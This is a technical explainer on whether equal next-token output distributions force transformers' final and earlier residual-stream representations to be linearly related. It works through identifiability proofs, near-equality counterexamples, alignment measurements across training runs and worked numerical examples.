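# Does identifiability of a transformer's output layer constrain its earlier residual-stream layers?

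## What do identifiability and the residual stream mean?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Two models can agree on all of these probabilities and still have different internal vectors, because different computations can give the same result. The question is whether agreement at the output also forces the models to be alike inside, and if so, how far down. Under stated conditions, the two models' last vectors before the output differ only by an invertible matrix. Most large language models are transformers, which build this last vector by adding each layer's output to a running sum, so it may seem that the earlier layers cannot vary much either.

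### How a transformer builds its last vector

A transformer first looks up a vector, the embedding h_0, for each token of the text. The embedding has d entries, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of K blocks then processes the vectors; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small nonlinear network that processes each token's vector separately.

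Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the blocks communicate only by reading from it and writing to it. In the now common arrangement that normalises the vector before each part reads it, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out in equations, block ℓ computes

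a_ℓ = Attention(Norm(h_(ℓ−1)))

m_ℓ = MLP(Norm(h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ))

u_ℓ = a_ℓ + m_ℓ

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + u_ℓ

The attention layer also uses the vectors at earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. The vector u_ℓ is the block's update. Applying the last line K times gives

h_K = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_K.

This identity holds exactly, whatever the blocks compute. The terms still depend on one another, because each block computes its update from a stream that includes the earlier updates. Changing u_1 will therefore in general change every later update. A later block can also remove what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a component of the stream and adding back its negative.

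Norm stands for layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size before something reads it. Two versions are in wide use:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β, where μ = (1/d) Σ h_i and σ = √((1/d) Σ (h_i − μ)²)

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/r, where r = √((1/d) Σ h_i²)

Here h_i is the i-th entry of h, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and training sets the gain γ and the bias β. With γ at 1 and β at 0, LayerNorm turns (1, 3, 5, 7) into roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). LayerNorm dates from *Layer Normalization* (2016). *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) dropped the subtraction of the mean, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's benefit comes from the rescaling. In its experiments, models performed about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. RMSNorm has since become the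 usual choice. Both methods give the same output for h and 10h, so the length of h cannot be recovered from the normalised vector.

After the last block the model normalises once more, and the result is the final representation, f(x) = Norm(h_K(x)), where x is the text so far and h_K(x) is the stream at its last token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding g(y). The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, its raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

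p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum over all tokens y′.

With RMSNorm, each logit is still a sum, which *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) decomposes into one term for the embedding and one for the output of each attention layer and MLP. However, all these terms are divided by r, which depends on the whole of h_K.

### Identifiability

Identifiability is a statistical term for a property of a class of models, not a single model. In the textbook sense, a class is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probability distributions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, explain that neural networks don't meet this definition because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function.

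Work on neural networks therefore relaxes the definition by comparing representations instead of parameters and requiring equality only up to a stated family of transformations. In the general definition from *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025), a class is identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two members with the same distribution are related by it.

For next-token prediction, the members of the class are pairs (f, g) that produce probabilities by the softmax formula above. Marconato and colleagues let f and g be any functions at all, so that only the dimension d limits what a model can express. The class is linearly identifiable if, whenever (f, g) and (f′, g′) give the same probabilities for every text and every token, there is one invertible matrix A such that

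f′(x) = A f(x) for every x.

The matrix has to be the same for all texts. If each text could have its own matrix, the claim would be trivial, because for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other.

For this class of models, the output probabilities determine f at best up to an invertible linear map. Replacing f with A f and g with A^(−T) g, where A is any invertible matrix and A^(−T) is the transpose of its inverse, leaves every logit unchanged because the two changes cancel in the dot product. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the one further freedom, which is to add the same vector to every unembedding. This shifts all the logits for a given text by the same amount, and the softmax removes the shift. Roeder and colleagues proved that, if the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space (the diversity condition), two models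 with equal probabilities have versions of f that differ only by an invertible matrix A.

Their theorem covers only the final representation. For an earlier layer, the question is whether equal probabilities imply h′_ℓ(x) = T(h_ℓ(x)) for all x, where T belongs to a family chosen in advance. This claim is strong if T must be linear, but if T can be any invertible function, it means little more than that both models keep the same texts distinct at layer ℓ. The architecture's symmetries also limit how strong the claim can be. In the simplified transformer of Elhage and colleagues, which omits layer normalisation, rotating the whole stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. No theorem about that class could therefore determine an earlier layer more precisely than up to a rotation.

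We also have to state which class of models we are considering. A smaller class contains fewer pairs of models that could have the same outputs but differ internally, so a representation that is not identifiable among all functions may be identifiable among transformers of one fixed architecture, or among those that training reaches.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the data's causes

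*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that the literature calls identifiability. Statistical identifiability concerns agreement across training runs. It requires that any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss produce the same representations, up to a transformation from a stated family. Representations in real networks never match perfectly, so the paper adds a tolerance ε and requires them to match only to within ε on essentially every input.

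Structural identifiability holds if every optimal model recovers the unobserved factors assumed to have generated the data, again up to a stated family and a tolerance. In the microscope images of cells that Nelson and colleagues study, these factors include biological differences between the cells and technical differences between laboratories or instruments. The idea has its own history in econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution.

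In a simple regression, statistical identifiability can hold when structural identifiability fails. Suppose a curve generated the data and a statistician fits a straight line. Under the usual assumptions, enough data will always lead to the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable. But no slope reproduces the curve, so the true relation is not structurally identifiable.

The question of whether two language models with equal outputs must have similar layers concerns only identifiability in the statistical sense. The models could be similar at every layer and still represent the world wrongly.

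The statistical definition applies to models that minimise the loss, while the linear theorem applies to models with equal output probabilities. If the model class contains the true next-token distribution, every minimiser reproduces that distribution, so all minimisers meet the theorem's condition. Two real models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, have outputs that are close at best.

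### What a linear map preserves

Suppose that f′(x) = A f(x) does hold. Which facts about the first model's representation carry over to the second?

Any linear probe on the first model has an equivalent on the second. A linear probe is a weight vector w, usually with a threshold, fitted to a model's stored vectors to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in English. Its score is w·f(x). In the second model, the weight vector A^(−T) w gives exactly the same score on every text, by the same cancellation as with the unembedding. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats this as a general requirement that a good probe on one model should have a counterpart on any model that behaves identically.

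Marconato and colleagues mention a case in which the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map changes both steps but keeps them parallel. It also maps lines to lines and planes to planes.

Angles, distances and the values of individual neurons (single entries of the vector) can differ between the two models. For example, if the first model represents one text as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), the angle between the two vectors falls from 90 to 45 degrees and the distance from about 1.41 to 1. The first entry differs between the texts in the first model but is 1 for both in the second. A linear probe can still separate the texts with the original scores of 1 and 0, but its weights must change from (1, 0) to (1, −1), so it has to use both entries.

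In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) order the common families of maps by what they preserve. The table follows their ordering and adds the signed permutations that Nelson and colleagues use.

| Maps allowed between the two representations | What they preserve | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Scores of linear probes with a threshold, parallel directions, dimensions of subspaces | Angles, distances, single neurons |
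| Rotations, reflections and shifts, with one common change of scale | Also angles between difference vectors | Distances, single neurons |
| Rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts) | Also distances | Single neurons |
| Reordering the entries and flipping their signs | Also single neurons, up to order and sign | Order and sign |

Many common measurements on language models belong in the lower rows. For example, the cosine between two feature directions can differ between the two models if they are related only by a linear map.

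The guarantee for probes is also limited, because it ensures that a matching probe exists but not that a particular fitting method will find it. Yao and colleagues point out that the common penalty on long weight vectors gives matching results only under rigid maps, because the length of w changes with A. The problem is worse for sparse probes, which may use only a few entries. When Lee and Kondor moved quadratic probes from one coordinate system to another by formula, the full probes reproduced their scores to machine precision, but the sparse ones failed.

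### Why earlier layers might be constrained, and why they might not

The argument for a constraint relies on the final state h_K being the sum of the embedding and every update, so that the state one block earlier differs from it only by u_K. If equal outputs fix h_K up to a linear map, then the embedding, the updates and their partial sums should not be able to vary much.

The argument against a constraint starts from the same sum, because different block outputs can add up to the same total. One block can write less and a later block can make up the difference. The blocks are also nonlinear, so two models could represent the same information quite differently in their middle layers and still bring it into the same form at the end. On this view, equal probabilities constrain the final vector that the unembedding acts on, but not how the model computes it.

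## How firmly does the output distribution fix the final representation?

Roeder and colleagues' proof of linear identifiability takes only a few lines and shows where each condition of the theorem is used. It starts from two models of the same width d, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that give every token the same probability after every text.

### The proof

Fix a text x and choose two tokens, a and b. Since the models agree on both probabilities, they agree on the ratio:

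p′(a | x) / p′(b | x) = p(a | x) / p(b | x).

The denominator in the softmax formula is the same for a and b, so it cancels and leaves

exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b)) = exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

This is one linear equation for f′(x), which has d entries, so d independent equations will determine it. Choose d pairs of tokens. Write the d differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a d × d matrix G, and the same differences for the second model as the columns of G′. The equations then become

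G′ᵀ f′(x) = Gᵀ f(x).

If G and G′ are both invertible, we can solve for f′(x):

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = G′^(−T) Gᵀ.

A is invertible because both of its factors are. (The paper's last equation has this matrix right, but the next line, which names A, omits a transpose. The slip does not affect the theorem.)

A depends only on the unembedding vectors, so it is the same for all texts, as the definition requires. The argument applies to each text separately, so if two models agree on only some texts, f′(x) = A f(x) still holds for those texts. The models also need to agree on only d + 1 tokens, not the whole vocabulary, if all the pairs share one token.

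The same matrix determines how the unembeddings change. Putting A f(x) in place of f′(x) in the logarithmic equation, for any token y and a fixed reference token y_0, gives

f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y_0)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y_0)) for every x.

If the vectors f(x) span the whole space, two vectors that have the same dot product with all of them must be equal, so

g′(y) − g′(y_0) = A^(−T) (g(y) − g(y_0)).

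Differences between unembeddings therefore transform by the inverse transpose of A, and Marconato and colleagues state the result in this form. Roeder and colleagues' definition instead requires a matrix B with g′(y) = B g(y) for the unembeddings themselves. This is too strong, because adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the output distribution unchanged but generally breaks that relation.

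A small example shows both changes. Suppose d = 2, three tokens have unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and f(x) = (1, 2) for some text x. The logits are 0, 1 and 2, and the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Now let A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first entry of a vector. The second model has f′(x) = (2, 2), and halving the first entry of each unembedding gives (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Its logits are again 0, 1 and 2.

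We can also apply the proof to these numbers. In both models, the log probability ratios relative to the first token are ln(0.2447/0.0900) = 1 and ln(0.6652/0.0900) = 2. In the first model, G is the identity matrix, so f(x) = (1, 2). In the second, G′ = diag(0.5, 1), so solving 0.5 f′_1 = 1 and f′_2 = 2 gives f′(x) = (2, 2). The output distribution fixes the log ratios, and each model's unembeddings then fix which vector produces them.

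### When the diversity condition holds

The proof needs G and G′ to be invertible, which is the diversity condition. A vocabulary of k tokens gives at most k − 1 independent differences, so k must be at least d + 1. An image classifier with 10 classes and a final representation of 512 entries does not meet this requirement. Language models meet it easily. For example, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many times its width.

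Having enough tokens does not guarantee that the differences are independent. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make them independent, because random vectors fall into a lower-dimensional subspace with probability zero. Nelson and colleagues give an equivalent condition, which is that the unembeddings of tokens drawn at random from the data have a positive definite covariance matrix. This means that the unembeddings vary at least a little in every direction.

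The theorem assumes that the output distributions are exactly equal, so it only requires the unembeddings to vary at least slightly in every direction. For real models, the amount of variation matters, because recovering f′(x) means multiplying the log ratios by G′^(−T), which has very large entries if the unembeddings hardly vary in some direction. A small difference in the log ratios can then become a large difference in the representation.

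Roeder et al. assume diversity for both models. Marconato et al. and Nielsen et al. assume it for only one, but also require that model's vectors f(x) to span the space. This is enough because G′ᵀ f′(x) = Gᵀ f(x). If G is invertible and the vectors f(x) span the space, the right-hand side takes d linearly independent values, so G′ must be invertible too.

### When it fails, or the widths differ

Suppose the three tokens in the example had the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The text with f(x) = (1, 2) would still get the logits 0, 1 and 2, but so would a text with f(x) = (1, 100), because the second entry no longer affects the logits. A second model could set that entry to any function of the text, however nonlinear, and have exactly the same output, so in general no matrix would relate the two models' representations.

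Marconato and colleagues work out what the output distribution still determines in such cases. Let F be the space spanned by the vectors f(x), and U the space spanned by the differences between unembeddings. Projecting U onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting F onto U gives a subspace N of the same dimension. Up to a shift common to all tokens, the logits depend only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of the unembedding differences in N. They call the dimension of M the model's effective complexity.

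Their theorem covers models of any two widths. Two models have the same output distribution if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate

- the M parts of their final representations, and
- the N parts of their unembedding differences,

with the two maps matched so that the dot products agree. In the modified example M and N are both the horizontal axis if the vectors f(x) span the plane, and the effective complexity is 1. A model of width 1 that keeps only the first entry of f(x) and gives the tokens the numbers 0, 1 and 2 has the same probabilities. The theorem matches the first entries and leaves the second entry of the wider model free.

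M cannot have more dimensions than the model, so two models with the same output distribution have an effective complexity no larger than the smaller width. For example, a model that uses all of its 4,096 dimensions can't have exactly the same output distribution as one of width 2,048. When both models have width d and effective complexity d, the theorem reduces to f′(x) = A f(x).

Marconato and colleagues also ask whether trained models use the freedom outside M and N. If models used it heavily, the meaningless components would account for most of the variance, and plots of the main directions of variation (principal component analysis) would mostly show them. Such plots of real models repeatedly show orderly parallel structure instead. Marconato and colleagues take this as a sign that the free components are small, and suggest two explanations: the diversity condition happens to hold, or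 the architecture and training algorithm favour some of the equivalent models over others. The plots alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Which linear properties hold in all or none

Researchers often find that language models represent some relation linearly, and usually find it in a handful of models. Marconato and colleagues ask which of these findings must carry over to every model with the same output distribution. Their central case is relational linearity. Take a text s and append a query q, for example "What is the written language?" The model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every s,

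f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q.

The representation of the text alone then contains, up to a fixed linear map and shift, what the model needs to answer the query.

If the diversity condition holds, one line shows that the property carries over. Multiplying both sides by A and using f(s) = A^(−1) f′(s), we get

f′(s followed by q) = (A A_q A^(−1)) f′(s) + A a_q,

which has the same form with a different matrix and shift. Running the argument backwards shows that if one model lacks the property, every equivalent model lacks it. In the general theorem the equation has to hold only within a chosen subspace of the unembedding differences, such as the one spanned by the names of languages. The subspace must lie in N, and the part of f(s) that the query uses must lie in M, since nothing constrains the rest.

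Two other properties follow from relational linearity, under mild conditions on the tokens involved, and are therefore also common to all equivalent models or absent from all of them:

- Linear subspaces. The dot product of f(s) with certain unembedding differences, such as "English" minus "other language", gives the log ratio of "yes" to "no" after the query "Is the text written in English?", up to a constant.
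- Linear probing. A linear function of f(s), put through a softmax, reproduces the model's own probabilities for a fixed set of answers to the query. The weights of this probe come directly from A_q and the unembeddings of the answers.

Parallelism is a weaker case, because the output distribution fixes it only within N. The paper proves that the difference between two unembeddings is parallel within N to the difference between two others exactly when the corresponding log ratios are proportional over all texts. For the pairs "easy"/"easiest" and "lucky"/"luckiest", this means that the log odds between the first two words are always the same multiple of the log odds between the other two. This condition depends only on probabilities, so every equivalent model shares it. Outside N, the differences need not stay parallel. If every f(x) lies on the horizontal axis, the differences (1, 0) and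 (2, 0) are parallel, but another model can replace them with (1, 0.3) and (2, −5) without changing any probability.

These results do not show whether a given model has a linear property, and they apply only to f. Marconato and colleagues mention evidence of relational linearity in the hidden layers of transformers, but their theorem does not cover those layers.

### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

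Everything so far assumes that two models have exactly the same distribution, which minimising the loss guarantees only if the model class contains the true distribution. Marconato and colleagues argue that it may not, because a fixed width limits which distributions a model can express, and because the softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. Nelson and colleagues don't need the class to contain the true distribution, as long as it contains a unique best approximation to it for each text. However, they define this approximation for given unembeddings, which real models learn as well, and they still need every token to have a positive true probability.

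Suppose, then, that the two models' log ratios differ, and let e(x) be the vector of the d differences. Repeating the proof gives

f′(x) = A f(x) + G′^(−T) e(x).

A small e(x) keeps the representations close to linearly related, unless G′^(−T) is very large. The usual measure of how far two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, does not keep e(x) small. For one text it is

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y | x) log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)), with the sum over all tokens y,

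and it weights each token by its probability. Suppose that one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0001 and 0.0019. The divergence is only about 0.005, yet the log ratio of the second token to the third is 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second. If we make the two rare tokens ten times rarer, the divergence falls by a factor of ten and the gap in log ratios stays the same.

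Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any ε, however small, there are two models whose average KL divergence is below ε and whose final representations are far from any linear relation. In two dimensions the construction is easy to picture:

1. Arrange the unembeddings around a circle of radius ρ, like the numbers on a clock. Let each f(x) point most nearly towards the unembedding of the token that is most likely after x.
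2. For the second model, shuffle the tokens around the circle. Move each f(x) along with its most likely token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's unembedding.
3. Increase ρ. The gap between the highest logit and the next one grows in proportion to ρ, so both models give nearly all the probability to the same token.

The divergence goes to zero as ρ grows, while the vectors f(x) do not change. For some shuffles, no linear map takes one arrangement to the other, because an invertible linear map of the plane either preserves or reverses the order of directions around the circle. Both models satisfy the diversity condition throughout.

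Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001. The construction also implies that if each input in a training dataset has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have dissimilar representations.

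The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that training finds them. Nielsen and colleagues provide some evidence on training from image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations, trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In one run the images of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The different orderings resemble the shuffled circle, but the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment therefore shows that models with nearly equal test losses can have different representations, but leaves open whether this happens in practice when their output distributions are nearly equal. Ten classes in two dimensions also almost have to be arranged around a circle.

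It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which would leave the log ratios of all the others almost unconstrained. But a language model often spreads its probability over many continuations, and then the KL divergence is sensitive to differences among them.

### A distance that does bound the difference

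A measure that guarantees similar representations has to compare log probabilities without weighting them by how likely each token is. Nielsen and colleagues define one, the log-likelihood variance distance. For a token y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over texts, of log p(y | x) − log p(y_0 | x), and s′(y) the same quantity for the second model. Then compute, over texts, the standard deviation of

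log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y),

do the same with y_0 in place of y in the two probabilities, and take the largest result over all tokens in the comparison. A second term does the same with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. Two more terms compare the scales, such as s(y) and s′(y), directly. They have a very small weight in the experiments, and are there to ensure that the distance is zero only for equal distributions. The distance is the largest of the four.

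The paper compares the two models' representations using a dissimilarity between 0 and 1. It standardises each entry, computes the matrix of covariances between the entries of one model's vectors and those of the other's, and subtracts the mean singular value of that matrix from 1. The result is 0 if the two sets of vectors match up to a rotation and a rescaling of individual entries. If the distance between the distributions is at most ε, the theorem bounds the dissimilarity between Gᵀ f(x) and G′ᵀ f′(x) by 2dε. The same bound holds for the unembeddings after a similar change of coordinates.

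The vectors Gᵀ f(x) are the model's log ratios, so this half of the theorem compares the log ratios of the two models. The result is therefore the same for every linearly equivalent version of f, but to recover f itself we again have to multiply by G^(−T).

The bound is also loose. Since the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). That threshold is about 0.00065 for a model of width 768 and 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 models, which have d = 2 and whose distance was about 1.55. The distance is a maximum over nearly the whole vocabulary, so one rare token on which the two models differ can make it large. Nielsen and colleagues note that the theorem requires all labels but one, and they conjecture that a well-chosen subset would be enough.

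Still, a smaller distance seems to go with more similar representations even where the bound doesn't apply. On a synthetic task of classifying points in the plane whose labels depend on their angle, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 16 to 256 and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had smaller and less variable distances between runs, and more similar representations. The representation was two-dimensional at every width, so the gain came from the size of the network that computed it.

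### How well trained models align

Roeder and colleagues likewise found that the representations of separate runs came closer to a linear relation as the amount of data, the size of the network and the length of training each increased. They also compared several layers of GPT-2. In a small word model with two-dimensional representations, a linear map fitted after training brought the representations of one run close to those of another.

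Nelson and colleagues measured the alignment of larger models, using the language model Pythia-160M, from a family of open research models, and the image classifier ResNet-18. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, loss and dataset but from separate training runs, and fitted the best map of each kind from one model's representations to the other's. The language-model comparison was meant to test Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the penultimate layer. The table gives the average distance that remains after the fit, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space (the largest distance between any two representations).

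| Pair of models | Reordering the entries | Rigid map with rescaling | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |

Nelson and colleagues tested their own theorem about earlier layers on ResNet-18 and on masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of their input. The theorem predicts agreement up to a nearly rigid map.

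The paper's numbers support a weaker claim than the excellent linear alignment it reports for the language models. The error of the best fit has to fall from left to right in the table for any pair of models, related or not, because every reordering is also a rigid map and every rotation is also a linear map. The table has no figure for a trivial fit, such as mapping every text to the average vector, so we cannot tell how much of the variation the linear map explains. Dividing by the largest distance rather than a typical one also makes the errors look smaller.

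For Pythia, the linear map lowers the error by only 13% compared with the rigid map, and for ResNet-18 by only 15%. The theorem allows two language models to differ by any invertible matrix, but the two Pythia runs were already almost as close after a rotation and one change of scale. Something in the architecture or the training must have kept them closer than the output distribution alone requires. The linear map lowers the error far more for the masked autoencoders (67% and 54%), although the theory predicts a rigid relation for them.

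The remaining error of 0.131 does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to equal distributions. If the diversity condition holds, an error that no linear map removes means that the two runs have different log ratios. The comparison does not include the distance between the outputs, so it can't show whether more similar outputs would have improved the alignment. With only one pair of Pythia runs, we also can't tell how much the error varies between seeds.

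Nelson and colleagues also tried to remove the linear freedom without using the second model. Whitening, which makes the entries uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, turns a linear relation between two models into a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) then looks for the rotation that makes the entries as independent as possible, which would leave only their order and signs undetermined. For the Pythia pair, whitening and ICA together lowered the error from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from the fitted rigid map. The corresponding shares were 40% for ResNet-18 and 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders.

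## What does the sum of the layers' updates determine?

To see what the linear theorem implies for the layers below the last, it helps to leave out layer normalisation at first. The final representation is then simply the last state of the residual stream, f(x) = h_K(x), and the theorem gives h′_K = A h_K for every text. Each stream is the sum of its embedding and its updates, so the case for a constraint on earlier layers rests on one equation:

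h′_0 + u′_1 + … + u′_K = A (h_0 + u_1 + … + u_K).

### Models that differ by one matrix throughout

The simplest way to satisfy the equation is to make every term on the left equal to A times the matching term on the right. Such models exist for every invertible A, and anyone can build one from a given transformer without normalisation:

1. Multiply every embedding by A.
2. In every block, multiply each weight matrix that reads from the stream by A^(−1), so that the block undoes A before it computes anything.
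3. Multiply each weight matrix that writes to the stream by A.
4. Replace every unembedding g(y) with A^(−T) g(y).

An MLP, for example, computes u = W_out φ(W_in h), where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The rebuilt MLP receives A h and computes

A W_out φ(W_in A^(−1) A h) = A W_out φ(W_in h) = A u.

The same cancellation happens in the attention layers, so they attend to the same tokens as before. The first block adds A u_1 to A h_0 to produce A h_1, the second produces A h_2, and so on through the last block. The new unembeddings then cancel A in the logits, so the two models output the same probabilities, and the same matrix A relates their residual streams at every layer.

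*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this construction to show the limits of an attack that recovers a model's unembedding matrix from its answers to ordinary queries. The attack recovers the matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix, and no number of queries could remove this ambiguity because the rebuilt model gives identical answers.

The addition in the residual stream also explains why the matrix has to be the same everywhere. If the stream arrives as A h and a block writes B u for a different matrix B, the new state is A h + B u, which is generally not a fixed matrix times h + u. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) met this requirement when rotating the stream of trained models to compress them, and had to carry the rotation back to the embedding and forward to the unembedding. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) tested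 the requirement on a small, randomly initialised transformer. One shared rotation left the model's next-token distribution essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each weight matrix changed it significantly.

The strongest argument for a constraint is that the final vector fixes A, and the layers' additions seem to make A apply to every earlier layer too.

But the argument covers only rewritings of one given model in new coordinates. It does not show that every model with the same output is such a rewriting. Sweeney (2026) makes the same distinction in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, noting that classifying the coordinate changes a transformer allows, as his theorem does, is different from asking what the input–output behaviour alone determines.

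Even the step from one matrix to several is smaller than it looks. Suppose that each layer has its own matrix, so that h′_ℓ = B_ℓ h_ℓ. The second model's updates must then be

u′_ℓ = B_ℓ u_ℓ + (B_ℓ − B_(ℓ−1)) h_(ℓ−1).

The extra term is a linear function of the incoming stream, and the block has to write it along with its usual output. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives an example with scalars in place of matrices. In the language model Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the stream from layer 20 upwards, while leaving it unchanged in earlier layers, changed no logit by more than 0.000014. The construction multiplies a block's whole output, including the part of the stream that normally passes through untouched. A standard transformer has no such multiplier, and the paper does not claim that a standard transformer could reproduce the effect. To do so, the block at layer 20 would have to write a copy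 of its incoming stream on top of twice its usual update.

Gong and colleagues point to a case in which separate matrices need no such correction. If a block's output is much larger than the stream it is added to, the sum is close to the output alone, and each layer's rotation can be nearly independent of the others. So the additions constrain neighbouring layers to share a rotation only to the extent that the updates are small compared with the stream.

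### One equation for K + 1 unknown vectors

If we know the first model and the matrix A, the sum gives one vector equation for the second model on a single text. The right-hand side is a known vector, and the left-hand side has K + 1 unknown vectors, one embedding and K updates. For a model with 96 blocks, like GPT-3, there are 97 unknown vectors, so we can choose 96 of them freely and solve for the last.

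The following pair of models has two blocks, width 2 and A equal to the identity matrix. It shows three texts.

| Text | h_1 | u_2 | h′_1 | u′_2 | h_2 = h′_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Third | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (5, −2) | (−5, 4) | (0, 2) |

The two models have the same final vectors and unembeddings, so they give the same probabilities. One block earlier, no matrix maps one model's vectors to the other's. A matrix that sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to themselves must also send (1, 1) to itself, but the second model has (5, −2) there. Its second block then adds a different update to reach the same final vector.

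The count overstates the freedom of real models because it treats the updates as vectors that we can choose separately for each text. In a transformer, a limited set of weights produces the updates for all texts, and each update depends on the state before it. For example, the second block in the table has to turn (5, −2) into (−5, 4) while treating the other two states as the first model does. It can do this only if its input differs between texts that need different outputs and its weights can express the function. The count therefore proves only that the sum alone cannot rule out transformers with equal outputs and unrelated middle layers, not that they exist. Any stronger constraint has to come from what the blocks can compute or what they learn in training.

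### What small updates still guarantee

The sum does constrain the states near the end, provided that the last updates are small. Call the mismatch at layer ℓ

D_ℓ = h′_ℓ − A h_ℓ.

Each block changes the mismatch by the difference between the two models' updates:

D_ℓ = D_(ℓ−1) + (u′_ℓ − A u_ℓ).

Equal output probabilities make the mismatch zero at the end, D_K = 0. Going back k blocks from there gives

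h′_(K−k) − A h_(K−k) = −[(u′_(K−k+1) − A u_(K−k+1)) + … + (u′_K − A u_K)].

The mismatch k blocks before the end is therefore minus the sum of the last k differences. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

|D_(K−k)| ≤ Σ (|u′_j| + ‖A‖ |u_j|), with the sum over the last k blocks,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector.

Suppose A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, so ‖A‖ = 1), the final vector has length 1 and every update has length 0.1. Each difference then has length at most 0.2, so the mismatch is at most 0.2k. If the k differences are at right angles to one another, the bound falls to 0.2√k by Pythagoras' theorem. The last column gives the largest possible angle between h′_(K−k) and A h_(K−k) without the right-angle assumption. Both vectors lie within 0.1k of A h_K, which has length 1, so the angle is at most 2 arcsin(0.1k).

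| Blocks before the end | Largest mismatch | Largest mismatch if the differences are at right angles | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 23° |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 60° |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 89° |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 180° |

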